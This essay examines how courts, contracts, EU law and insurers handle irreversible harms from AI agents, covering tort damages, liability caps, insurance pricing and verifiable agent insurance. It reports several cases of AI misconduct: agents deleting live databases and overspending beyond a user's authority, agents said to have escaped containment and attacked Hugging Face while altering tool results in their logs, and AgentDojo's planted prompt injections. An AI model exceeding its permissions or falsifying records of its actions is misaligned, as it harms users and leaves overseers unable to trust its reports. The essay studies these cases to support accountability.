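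John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky think tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence and trespass, gives victims a power to seek redress through the courts, which they may decide not to use. They deny that it exists to make wrongdoers undo what they did. Stone (2025), in *Rights, Remedies, and Normative Uncertainty about Justice*, reports their argument that a defendant has no legal duty to pay damages until a court gives judgment. If the duty followed directly from the breach, the company would have owed the shop $40,000 from the day of the deletion. Courts often add interest for the period before judgment, which gives Gardner's view some support, but they do not generally treat the delay in paying as a further wrong.

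Goldberg (2006), in *Two Conceptions of Tort Damages*, adds that the idea that damages should make the victim whole is fairly recent. William Blackstone, whose eighteenth-century *Commentaries* shaped English and American law, wrote that damages should give the victim satisfaction but, as far as Goldberg could find, never wrote of making anyone whole. Lawyers did not closely link tort law to full repayment of the loss until the mid to late nineteenth century. Goldberg calls the older idea fair compensation. A jury following it considers the loss, the defendant's behavior, any mitigating circumstances and the balance of power between the two sides, so it may award more or less than the loss.

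The shop would probably get about $40,000 under either approach. The owner of the photographs might get much more under fair compensation, because the jury could also consider the company's conduct, such as leaving out a confirmation step to save money. A jury that looks only at the loss may find nothing it can put a price on. Goldberg's account seems to better describe what courts can do about irreplaceable things, though it gives a jury even less guidance on the amount.

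Stone argues that courts should set fair default awards that help the two sides negotiate what one owes the other. Many disputes end in a settlement, and the parties bargain around what a court would probably award, so the rules on damages matter even to victims who never reach a courtroom.

### The records and the photographs in court

To recover $40,000, the shop has to prove that it lost $40,000, and the deleted records were its best evidence of who owed it money. A court could resolve some doubts about the shop's accounts against the company that destroyed them, on the principle applied in *Armory v Delamirie* (1722). In that case, a goldsmith refused to return a jewel that a chimney sweep's boy had found. Since nobody could examine the jewel, the judge told the jury to assume that it was of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced it. The shop would still need some evidence,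 such as bank statements or earlier years' sales, and a court would deduct any loss that the shop could reasonably have avoided.

The shop's position is weaker if it had no contract with the company. Many common-law courts refuse to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss when the defendant has not injured the claimant or damaged the claimant's property. Judges have disagreed about whether deleting data counts as damaging property.

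For the photographs, a court would usually begin with their market value, which is close to zero. If there is no market, it may consider their value to the owner, but the traditional rule excludes sentimental value. A court can stretch that rule, as Washington State's supreme court did in *Mieske v. Bartell Drug Co.* (1979). A family had taken 32 reels of home movies to a drugstore to have them joined onto larger reels, and the films were lost. The store argued that it owed only the cost of blank film. The court upheld an award of $7,500, reasoning that the jury could consider the films' value to the family as long as it left out any unusual sentimental value.

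Home movies seem to have little value to a family apart from sentiment, so the court was probably compensating for some sentimental value while calling it something else. In *Brown v. Frontier Theatres* (1963), where a fire had destroyed family heirlooms, the Texas Supreme Court openly allowed an award to reflect the owner's feelings, because the main value of such things is sentimental. A court that follows the stricter rule might award the photographs' owner little more than the price of a memory card.

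### Why a death can cost less than an injury

Under the old common law, a family had no claim for the death of a relative who was killed. An English judge stated that rule in *Baker v Bolton* (1808), and Parliament changed it with the Fatal Accidents Act of 1846. The Act let close relatives sue for their own losses, and American states later passed similar laws. In most places the main claim still belongs to the surviving relatives, and nobody gets damages for the decades that the patient in the medicine case would have enjoyed. A few American states do count that loss.

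Suppose the patient earned $50,000 a year, of which $35,000 supported a family, and had 30 working years left. The table compares the patient's death with paralysis requiring $80,000 of care a year for 40 years. It leaves out awards for pain and grief, and the reduction courts make when they award future losses as a lump sum.

| Outcome | Lost earnings or support | Care | Funeral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
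| Paralysis | $1,500,000 | $3,200,000 | $0 | $4,700,000 |
| Death, with a family to support | $1,050,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $1,060,000 |
| Death, with no dependants | $0 | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The largest difference between damages for injury and damages for death is the cost of care, which only a living person needs. A dead person's lost earnings count only to the extent that other people would have received them. Damages for pain before death depend on whether the victim felt it for long enough. In *Hicks v Chief Constable of the South Yorkshire Police* (1992), the House of Lords awarded nothing for the final moments of two sisters crushed in the Hillsborough stadium disaster, because it treated that brief suffering as part of the death itself.

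Awards for grief do not necessarily make up the shortfall in compensation. In England and Wales, a small group of relatives can share a fixed bereavement payment, which the government set at £15,120 in 2020. American juries can award much more where state law allows it.

The result is a legal version of Smilansky's paradox, but it comes partly from rules that legislators could change. Although no law can compensate the dead patient, legislators can let the estate sue for the lost years of life, as some American states do. The amount the defendant owes would then depend less on whether the patient had children.

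### Asking a court to forbid the act

A court can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or to refrain from it. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, an injunction protects the claimant with a property rule, because anyone who wants to do what it forbids must first get the claimant's agreement. In England, courts of law once awarded damages, while separate courts of equity issued injunctions, but only if damages were inadequate. The same judges now usually do both, but they have kept this test as the irreparable injury rule, under which a claimant can get an injunction only by showing that money would not be an adequate remedy.

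If the company had announced that it would erase both sets of files on 1 June, the owner of the photographs would have had a better case for an injunction than the shop, which could more easily wait and collect its $40,000. So the rule gives the strongest advance protection to the people damages would help least.

The legal scholar Douglas Laycock examined more than 1,400 cases for *The Death of the Irreparable Injury Rule* (1991) and concluded that judges hardly ever refuse a final injunction because damages would be enough. They treat damages as adequate only if the claimant can use the money to replace exactly what was lost. Money can do that for wheat or standard machine parts, but for few of the things people go to court to protect. Laycock found that when judges do refuse, they have other reasons, such as hardship to the defendant or a threat to free speech, and he wanted them to give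 those reasons openly. His argument would help the shop, since money can replace its income but cannot buy the same records.

In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the US Supreme Court still listed irreparable injury among the things a claimant must show to get a permanent injunction. Laycock also accepted that the irreparable injury rule matters for preliminary injunctions, which a judge grants before a trial has established who is right. Most attempts to stop an irreversible action would need a preliminary injunction. To get one in a US federal court, the claimant must show that irreparable harm is likely, that the claim will probably succeed, and that an order would be fair to both sides and in the public interest.

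An injunction cannot stop a single command that nobody foresees, because even an urgent hearing takes hours or days, and the agent at PocketOS deleted the company's volume in nine seconds. Injunctions are useful against a plan the claimant knows about, such as a scheduled shutdown or a policy of stopping benefits automatically. They can also stop a company from running a dangerous agent again.

AI companies rely on the idea of irreparable injury. OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 state that damages alone would not be a sufficient remedy for leaked confidential information, and entitle the injured party to seek a court order. They contain no similar statement about deleted data, which can be just as hard to replace.

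### What a claimant has to prove

A claimant who sues in negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss of a kind it could have foreseen. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. But American courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers if they see the technology as socially useful, the law professor Ryan Calo told Axios in the August 2026 article *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Claimants would then have to prove that a company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, while the standards for good practice are still taking shape.

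Foreseeability is hard to establish when an AI agent causes harm. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) argues that neither the developer nor the user may be able to foresee the particular steps that lead to it. Anat Lior, another law professor, has suggested judging foreseeability more generally, since companies know that their models sometimes fail even if they cannot say how. Yao accepts that this may establish a duty but thinks it does little to settle how to divide the blame. Lior's approach seems right for deletions, because after the publicity about Replit in 2025, a company could hardly say that nobody had imagined an agent deleting a live database.

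In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) thinks scholars have exaggerated how far AI disrupts the law. Courts already decide medical cases in which nobody can be sure whether better treatment would have saved the patient. He also proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, like a weak bolt in one car. That would help claimants because American law generally makes sellers strictly liable for manufacturing defects, whereas claimants who allege a design defect often have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed.

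Causation can be hard to prove even when the carelessness is obvious. Suppose the shop shows that the company should have required confirmation before a deletion. If the company has records of the shop's staff approving every other confirmation prompt within a second, it can argue that one more prompt would not have prevented the deletion.

Several defendants may share the fault. At PocketOS, they could include the customer that left a token where the agent could use it, the host whose interface had no undo, and the businesses behind the agent and the model. Many courts reduce an award by the claimant's share of the fault. If the shop was 30% responsible because it kept no backup, its $40,000 award would fall to $28,000. Yao notes that a California law known as AB 316 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the system's autonomy as a standalone defence.

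It may be unclear what the user authorised. Yao describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. He had authorised the agent to arrange access, but apparently not to spend that much. Yao proposes that courts search the interaction log for the point where the agent departed from the user's request.

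The company being sued may be the only one with a log of what the AI agent did, so users may have to get their evidence from it (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026, *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*). The log may also be wrong. The paper cites an investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped containment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed, agents had altered the results their tools returned.

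A court can sometimes infer fault without knowing what happened inside the model. Lior told Axios that a self-driving car running a red light may be enough by itself for a court to do so. The shop could make a similar argument if it had told an agent to tidy a server and the agent wiped its only order records. The family in the medicine case might find that argument harder to make, because pharmacies cancel deliveries for many legitimate reasons.

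### The lawsuits against chatbot makers

The most prominent American cases are about conversations with chatbots rather than deleted data. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had talked at length with the company's chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge was willing to treat the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

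Causation is especially contentious in such cases because courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the link to anyone else's carelessness. There are exceptions, such as when the defendant had a duty to protect the person. A settlement avoids that question and pays the family sooner, but it usually includes no finding that the company did wrong, so the family doesn't get the public declaration that Hershovitz thinks a victim is owed.

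Axios counted a dozen lawsuits in August 2026 alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to wrongful death, mental distress or a public nuisance. Patients have also sued health insurers, alleging that AI systems improperly denied them care their doctors had recommended.

State governments can also act. Axios reported that more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face attack, which suggests they may investigate it under existing consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime laws. A state can investigate on a scale that few families could afford, and in a consumer-protection case it can often ask for penalties and a change in the company's conduct. But penalties generally go to the state, so bereaved relatives may still need to file their own lawsuits.

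### Limits in the contract

A customer who can prove their whole case may still recover very little, because the contract limits what the provider owes. Hua and colleagues report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms both capped liability at twelve months of fees, subject to exceptions. Anthropic's current *Commercial Terms of Service* still has a cap. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page that tracks changes to OpenAI's contract, describes the same limit in a text dated 1 January 2026, and had recorded no change as of its last capture in October.

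| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Most the provider owes | What the customer paid in the previous 12 months | What the customer paid in the previous 12 months |
| Losses it excludes | Indirect losses, including lost profits | Indirect losses, including lost profits, revenue and data |
| Exceptions to the cap | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities and the customer's own fees | Indemnities |

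An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages, for example when a third party sues a customer over copyright. Gross negligence means a failure far worse than ordinary carelessness.

Suppose the shop had paid the provider $200 a month, or $2,400 a year, on terms like these. The most it could recover would be $2,400, or 6% of its $40,000 loss. If $25,000 of the loss was revenue it could not collect and $15,000 was staff wages, Anthropic's terms exclude the $25,000 before the cap applies. An arbitrator might also exclude the wages as a cost of losing data, and then the shop would get nothing. Under OpenAI's terms, if the shop proved gross negligence, neither the cap nor the exclusion of indirect losses would apply, and it could claim the full $40,000.

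Both companies also send disputes to arbitration, a private hearing that replaces a court case, and Anthropic's customers give up the right to join a class action. Few businesses would pay a lawyer to pursue $2,400. Hua and colleagues note that Replit's refund to Jason Lemkin depended on its chief executive's goodwill.

There is a reasonable case for capping liability between businesses. A provider that charges $200 a month cannot know whether the files on a customer's server are worth $500 or $5 million, while the customer can find out and back them up. Without a cap, the provider would have to charge every customer for the risk posed by the few with the most to lose. This argument is weaker when the customer has no practical way to prevent the loss or has never been told what the agent can access.

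The law sometimes overrides a contract's limits on damages. California law governs Anthropic's terms for American customers, and the state's supreme court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025) that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury. That ruling will seldom help after an accident. Consumers may have a better chance of defeating a limit. OpenAI's terms for individuals, which ConductAtlas quotes, exclude damages for lost data and cap all claims at the greater of twelve months of payments and $100. In the home movies case, the drugstore's receipt limited its responsibility to the cost of the film, and the Washington court refused to enforce that limit because it was unconscionable.

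A cap does not bind people who are not party to the contract, so the dead patient's family could sue the developer for the full amount. The developer may then be able to recover that money from its customer. Under OpenAI's May 2025 terms, customers must indemnify it against third-party claims related to applications they build, and the cap does not apply to indemnities. If the pharmacy had built its agent on OpenAI's model, it could have to pay the family's award against OpenAI as well as its own share.

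### What European law adds

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) replaces a 1985 directive. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and the directive applies to products that companies put on the market after that date. Older products stay under the old rules, although a substantial update can make an existing system count as a new product.

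Under the directive, software is a product, including AI systems used through the cloud, and its developer is a manufacturer. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer cannot limit this liability by contract.

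The directive also covers destroyed or corrupted data, including the cost of recovering it. A victim who can restore the data for free from a backup does not necessarily have a loss to compensate.

The shop would still get nothing, even though it has the clearest case of the three for full compensation, because money can replace what it lost. The directive excludes data that people use for professional purposes, even if they also use it privately. The stated reason for the exclusion is to avoid too many lawsuits.

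The photographs are private data, and their owner could claim the cost of trying to recover them. But the directive requires compensation only for material losses, and each member state decides whether to compensate non-material ones such as distress. The owner's main loss is non-material, so whether it is compensated may depend on the country. In the medicine case, the directive covers death, including funeral costs and lost income, while national law determines how much the family receives.

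Jake Moffatt could not have used the directive either. It does not treat information as a product. Purely financial loss, discrimination and invasion of privacy also do not by themselves make a manufacturer liable under it. Someone who loses a benefit because of a faulty automated decision would usually have to rely on other laws.

A second European Commission proposal, made in 2022, could have helped such people. It would have let courts presume that an AI system had caused the damage unless the defendant showed otherwise, according to the European Parliament's page *AI liability directive*. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it planned to drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). The formal withdrawal appeared in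 the EU's Official Journal on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025).

The product directive provides similar help with evidence, so consumers injured by defective AI products have lost little from the withdrawal. The shop, and anyone suing a business or public body over how it used an AI system, must generally prove fault under national law, and the other side often holds the evidence they need.

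## Insurance and money set aside in advance

A shop can win its case and still collect very little, because its contract caps what the other company owes or because that company has no money. Insurance mainly helps when the company has no money. An insurer takes premiums from many customers and uses them to pay the few who suffer a loss. Because the insurer must set a price before anything goes wrong, a company whose agent has permission to delete files may pay more from the first day, whereas a lawsuit would cost it nothing until after an accident.

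### Cover for one's own losses and for other people's claims

First-party insurance covers the policyholder's own losses. Liability insurance covers what the policyholder owes to other people, and usually the cost of defending against their claims.

Suppose the shop in the records case had first-party cover for lost data, with a $25,000 limit and a $5,000 deductible (the part of each loss that the policyholder bears). Its insurer would pay $25,000 of the $40,000 loss, and the shop would not have to prove that anyone was careless. A cap in the shop's contract with its provider would not reduce that payment, but it would limit what the insurer could later recover from the provider.

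The shop would gain much less if only the company that ran the agent had insurance. A liability insurer pays what its customer legally owes, so the shop would still have to prove its case and any cap would still apply. The insurance would help the shop only if the company could not have paid from its own funds.

Liability insurance matters more in the medicine case. On the figures in the previous section, a pharmacy could owe $1,060,000 for the death of a patient with a family to support. If it has no insurance and only $200,000 in assets, the family can collect no more than that. The owner of the photographs would get little from either kind of policy. A liability insurer would pay only what a court awards, which may be close to nothing, and in Cook and Graham's model the owner would not choose to buy first-party cover.

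### How insurers build a premium

The core of a premium is the expected loss, which is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, set out a formula for AI agents:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − margin)

Severity is the average cost of an incident, probability is the chance of one each time the agent is used, and exposure is how much the agent is used. The next two factors adjust the price for how the customer has set up the agent and what industry it works in. The accumulation factor accounts for the risk that many customers suffer losses at once.

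If an agent carries out 10,000 tasks a year and one task in 200,000 causes a $40,000 loss, the expected loss is $2,000 a year. If the agent asks for confirmation before deleting anything, the insurer might apply a system factor of 0.8, which lowers the figure to $1,600. A sector factor of 1 and an accumulation factor of 1.25 bring it back to $2,000, and a margin of 20% of the premium makes the premium $2,500. Without the confirmation step, the system factor might be 1.2 and the premium $3,750. The step would then save the company $1,250 a year in premiums, and the company would probably add it if the extra clicks cost less than that.

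The arithmetic is simple, but the figures it needs are hard to get. Lead author Cristian Trout works for AIUC, which sells this kind of insurance, but he acknowledges in the paper how little insurers know. Public databases of AI incidents rarely give costs in dollars. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, found no published record of how claims had developed for any of the specialist AI insurance products they examined. Two of the main sellers had been writing such policies for less than two years.

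An insurer can learn little from a short record without accidents. If 1,000 similar customers have gone a year without a $40,000 deletion, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as three in 1,000, so each customer's expected annual loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to $120. More years of data would normally narrow that range. But Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so last year's claims came from agents that did different work.

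They recommend that insurers test the current system instead. Insurers would use ordinary trials to estimate how often the agent fails, and red teaming, in which testers try to make it misbehave, to learn how bad a failure could be. This seems better than waiting for claims, although a test may miss a deletion that happens once in 200,000 tasks.

### When one model fails for many customers

Insurance normally becomes safer for the insurer as it takes on more customers. Suppose 1,000 customers each have an independent 5% chance of losing $40,000 in a year. The insurer expects to pay $2 million, and in most years its payout will be within about $550,000 of that.

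If there is also a 1% chance that a faulty update to one model causes every customer to lose $40,000 in the same year, the expected loss per customer rises only from $2,000 to $2,380. But if that happens, the insurer owes its 1,000 customers $40 million after collecting perhaps $3 million in premiums. Signing up 100,000 customers would not help, because the payout would grow in proportion, to $4 billion.

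Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, give the general result. If a shared failure happens with probability *q*, the variance of the average loss never falls below

q(1 − q) × (average loss in a shared failure − average loss otherwise)²

however many customers there are. In the example, this leaves a standard deviation of about $3,800 per customer, which is more than the expected loss itself.

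The danger is realistic because three providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, account for over 80% of business use of such models, according to a figure that Trout and colleagues cite. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's mistake. Leung and colleagues found no product that covered this combined risk across insurers. Businesses can reduce their exposure by keeping a second provider ready, and some researchers propose state-backed pools for the largest losses.

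For now, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures in the underlying model. They acknowledge that without good logs it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the customer's set-up caused a loss. A customer who bought cover for an agent's mistakes could therefore have to argue, after a deletion, that the model did not cause it.

### What businesses could buy in 2026

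Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has sold AI cover since 2018. Newer sellers include Armilla, which works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). In November 2026 Cowbell, a US cyber insurer, launched a policy for small and medium-sized businesses that use AI agents (Bacudo, 2026, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*).

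| Seller | What triggers cover | Whose losses | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI system performs worse than its seller guaranteed | The seller's, when it has to pay its customers | Set for each guarantee |
| Armilla | Model errors and agent failures | Claims by others | $25 million |
| AIUC | Agent failures such as false output, leaked data or copyright infringement | Claims by others | $50 million |
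| Cowbell | An agent exceeds its authorised scope, acts without required approval or produces unsafe output, among other events | The business's own, and claims by others | Bacudo gives no figure |

In one of Cowbell's own examples, an AI agent that handles a firm's bills misreads which ones have been approved. It pays some of them twice and pays for cancelled orders, without human sign-off. One of the suppliers then goes into liquidation, so the firm cannot get all its money back. The policy may cover this kind of loss, along with the cost of investigating it and isolating the agent.

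Cowbell sells the policy on a "non-admitted" basis, which means the insurer has no ordinary licence in the customer's state. If such an insurer fails, the state's guarantee fund will usually not pay its claims. A buyer therefore has reason to check the insurer's finances as well as the policy.

Most businesses have bought nothing of this kind. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in "silent" coverage, older policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. Insurers are now removing some of that coverage. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced an optional exclusion for general liability policies. According to the law firm Fenwick, it removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI. The insurer W.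 R. Berkley has filed a much broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional errors. Trout and colleagues report that state regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusions insurers have submitted.

Erin Kenneally, whose company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, says insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it (Hinton 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Leung and colleagues' results look more favourable. Across 55 kinds of AI threat and 26 products and exclusions, they found 243 combinations in which a product appeared to offer cover and 91 in which a policy excluded the threat. But these counts are based on insurers' public statements, not on contract wording or customer numbers. A specialist product with few buyers can add dozens of combinations, while one standard exclusion could affect thousands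 of businesses.

A policy that expressly covers AI can also cap AI claims below its overall limit. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) gives the example of a $5 million cyber policy that pays at most $500,000 for an AI claim.

Several irreversible harms fall outside these policies. If the pharmacy's general liability policy contains the new exclusion, it may not pay for a patient's death, and the family would depend on the pharmacy having professional or specialist cover. Leung and colleagues found no product that claimed to cover harm from AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval. These products are for businesses, so someone who loses photographs through a personal AI assistant would have to rely on the provider's insurance.

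### Is it a cyber event if the agent already had access?

A traditional cyber policy covers losses from a security event, such as a hacker entering a system or an employee stealing data. It may pay for restoring systems, lost business and legal costs, which is the help a company needs after an agent deletes its database. But an agent can cause that loss using access the company gave it, without any intruder.

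Salangsang thinks that a cyber policy might not cover a deletion like the one at PocketOS, because the agent used valid credentials. QBE's global head of cyber is more optimistic, saying in Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) that losses remain covered if AI, "a risk amplifier", leads to a conventional cyber incident. That leaves open whether an agent's unwanted deletion is a conventional incident. Armilla's chief executive says that cyber policies will certainly cover some losses caused by agents, but that cases with no attacker and no unauthorised use of credentials are harder. His company sells cover for this gap, which gives him a commercial reason to emphasise it, but the policy wording does make these cases difficult.

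At PocketOS, the answer could depend on what "unauthorised" means. If, as Jer Crane says, nobody granted the agent the token it found, a lawyer could argue that its access was unauthorised even though the token was valid. That argument would have been much weaker if Crane had deliberately given the agent the token to manage storage, though the loss would have been the same.

Claims Journal also reports that some insurers may decide that a costly decision by an agent that worked as designed is not a cyber event. Businesses that give their agents wide permissions could then have the least cyber cover for those agents' actions. Cowbell's policy avoids part of this dispute because it can apply when an agent exceeds its scope or acts without required approval, even if nobody broke in.

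### Safeguards that insurers require or reward

An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to ask how a customer prevents them. Trout and colleagues list questions that underwriters, the people who decide whether to insure a customer and at what price, may want to ask. These include whether the agent recommends actions or carries them out, how much human oversight there is, how often people overrule the agent, what it can access, and whether the business can restore an earlier version of its systems.

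AIUC ties its insurance to an audit against its own standard. Cowbell assesses how closely a business monitors its AI tools, how much authority they have and what controls apply to them. Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million in October 2026, plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

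Insurers could easily include human approval of destructive actions in these assessments, but it is not yet a standard condition of insurance. Trout and colleagues treat oversight as something insurers can ask about and reward. Cowbell's policy can cover an agent that acts "without required approval", but that wording helps only a business that required approval. A business that let its agent pay every bill without approval would need another trigger for coverage, such as inaccurate output.

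Older kinds of insurance suggest how large the reward for precautions could be. Trout and colleagues report discounts of up to 25% for cyber customers with strong security, including good backups, and nuclear insurance premiums that vary by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports. They also cite a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses rose over four years by about 70% among insured firms and by 250% across the economy. Insurers' conditions may explain part of that difference, but firms that buy insurance may already have been more careful.

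### Verifiable agent insurance, step by step

Hua and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed verifiable agent insurance, a system that pays a user automatically when an agent breaks a specific promise. It uses a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and releases it under fixed rules. It also uses hashes, which are short codes that are calculated from data and change if anyone alters it.

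1. The company that provides the agent makes a promise that software can check, such as "this assistant will email only the addresses on this list". It records the payout and a hash of the rule on the blockchain, so it cannot quietly change either.
2. The provider deposits money in the smart contract. In the paper's example, it deposits 1 ether, a digital currency, and promises 0.1 ether for each violation, which is enough for ten payouts.
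3. While the agent works, a recorder notes each tool it uses, the instructions it gives that tool, the result and any approval from the user. After each entry, the recorder signs a hash of everything so far and sends it to the user. It also posts hashes to the blockchain from time to time. The full record stays with the provider, because it may contain private data.
4. A user who thinks the agent broke the promise files a challenge and puts down a bond. The normal deadline is 30 days after the session ends.
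5. The provider has three days to hand the record to an independent verifier, who compares it with the hashes and runs the rule. If the record is missing or someone has altered it, the user wins.
6. If the user wins, the smart contract pays the fixed sum and returns the bond. If the user loses, the provider keeps the bond.

The signed hashes protect the user against a dishonest provider. In two of the researchers' 16 test challenges, the agent wrote a file where it had promised not to, and the provider deleted the entry for that action before posting any hash of the record. The user won the challenge if they had kept the signed hash and lost otherwise. The recorder added less than a tenth of a second to each action, and posting a session's hashes cost less than one cent.

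In theory, the method works well for the deletion at Replit. If Replit had promised that its agent would not use the database tool destructively without approval, and had recorded approvals, the verifier could have found the violation without relying on the agent's account. The method works less well when an agent types commands into a general-purpose tool. The provider can promise to get approval for the exact command, but the verifier cannot tell from the record which files the command deleted.

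### How often it detects a broken promise

Hua and colleagues tested the system on three existing benchmarks. AgentDojo hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads, to test whether the agent will send money or private data to an attacker. In τ³-bench, agents handle customer service for an airline and a shop, and must follow rules such as confirming a change with the customer before making it. ClawsBench gives an agent office tasks in simulated email, document and chat services.

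The researchers first used the records the benchmarks already produced. They then changed τ³-bench and ClawsBench to record more information in a structured form. For example, a customer's approval, previously just a sentence somewhere in the conversation, became a separate entry linked to an exact action.

| Benchmark | Runs with a violation | Detected from original records | Detected from structured records |
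|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 427 | 399 (93.4%) | Not retested |
| τ³-bench | 274 | 49 (17.9%) | 164 (59.9%) |
| ClawsBench | 8 | 3 (37.5%) | 3 (37.5%) |
| All | 709 | 451 (63.6%) | 566 (79.8%) |

The overall rates depend heavily on AgentDojo, which supplied most of the violations and where a simple list of permitted recipients catches most attacks. The whole improvement came from τ³-bench. The τ³-bench result matters more for contesting an AI's actions, because many of the violations missed there involved an action the customer had not approved, and the lack of approval is hard to prove without a clear record of approvals.

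The count of violations is uncertain. For τ³-bench and ClawsBench, three language models voted on whether each run broke a rule. When people checked 30 ClawsBench runs, they found five violations, only one of which the models had caught. The rates also assume that somebody files a challenge, but the user has to notice the problem first.

The system wrongly reported a violation in 20 of the 298 runs without one (6.7%), and in 22 (7.4%) when it used structured records. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address. The system counted the email as a violation because her address appeared only in his message, not on the list of permitted recipients.

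A 7.4% false-positive rate could be expensive if real violations are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sessions contain a violation. At the rates in the study, the system would catch about 80 of them and wrongly flag about 730 other sessions. If every user with a flagged session filed a challenge, about nine in ten payouts would go to people whose agent had kept its promise. The false-positive rate may be lower in ordinary sessions than in the benchmarks, but a provider would want to check that before depositing much money.

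### A payout fixed in advance

The payout is the same whatever the loss. If a provider promises $500 for any deletion without approval, a user who loses a duplicate file and a shop that loses $40,000 both get $500. A fixed sum means the two sides don't have to argue about what the destroyed data was worth, and the owner of the photographs might get more this way than from a court. But the sum would fully compensate someone only by coincidence, and Hua and colleagues have not worked out how providers should set it.

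Despite its name, the system is closer to a security deposit than to insurance, because the provider pays from its own money and the risk isn't spread across many companies. A fault that affected many sessions would quickly exhaust the deposit. If an update made the agent break the same promise in 1,000 sessions, a deposit large enough for ten payouts would cover the first ten claims, and the other users would wait for money that might never arrive. A provider could also cause violations in its own sessions and claim the deposit back before real users could, although this would be publicly visible and probably ruin its reputation.

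Hua and colleagues describe another 2026 system, Recourse, which also uses deposits from providers but requires them to specify in advance how to repair any damage. Repair would usually serve a victim better than a fixed sum, but each tool needs its own repair procedure, and none exists for an action that nobody can reverse. Its developers tested Recourse only on synthetic data and failures they introduced themselves.

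### Setting the price from an agent's own records

Similar records could help an insurer set a premium. Xu and colleagues propose basing the price of each job on the customer, the task and the agent's actions, since the same model may do no harm in a test environment and cause a very large loss at a bank. Their method gives each action a score based on how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, when it comes in the task and how clearly a loss could be traced to it. It then multiplies this score by a measure of irreversibility, so an agent that only reads files scores zero. The premium combines the expected claim with a charge based on the average claim in the worst 5% of cases.

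In a test on simulated customers, charging every customer of an AI product the same price was off from the expected claim by $17,700 on average, while pricing from records was off by $569. A single price also made low-risk customers overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 a job, so they would tend to leave and the price for everyone else would rise. But the researchers' method had a large advantage, because they generated the "correct" losses with their own rules and the method used much of the same information as those rules. In a test on 5,000 real coding records, a failed job got a higher risk score than a successful one only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

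Trout and colleagues would also use records, including how often an agent takes high-impact actions and whether human checkpoints work as intended. They suggest that insurers get this information from the companies that run the models. This would be convenient, but customers would have to let insurers see much of their activity. Trout and colleagues put more weight on testing the system directly than Xu and colleagues do. Insurers probably need both records and tests, because a customer's records show ordinary use well but may contain no catastrophic actions.

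Xu and colleagues found that accurate prices did not prevent any losses. Losses fell only when the system could also stop an agent or send an action to a person for review. The researchers assigned dollar losses to 1,000 real coding records, and on these records such controls reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. The controls required review of 18.8% of jobs, while a panel of AI reviewers had to review 51.3% to give the same protection.

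Their rule calls for review when the claim it is likely to prevent would cost more than the review. That would protect the shop's order records, since a claim for those could reach $40,000, but it would let an agent delete someone's only photographs of a parent without asking, because the expected claim for them is close to zero.

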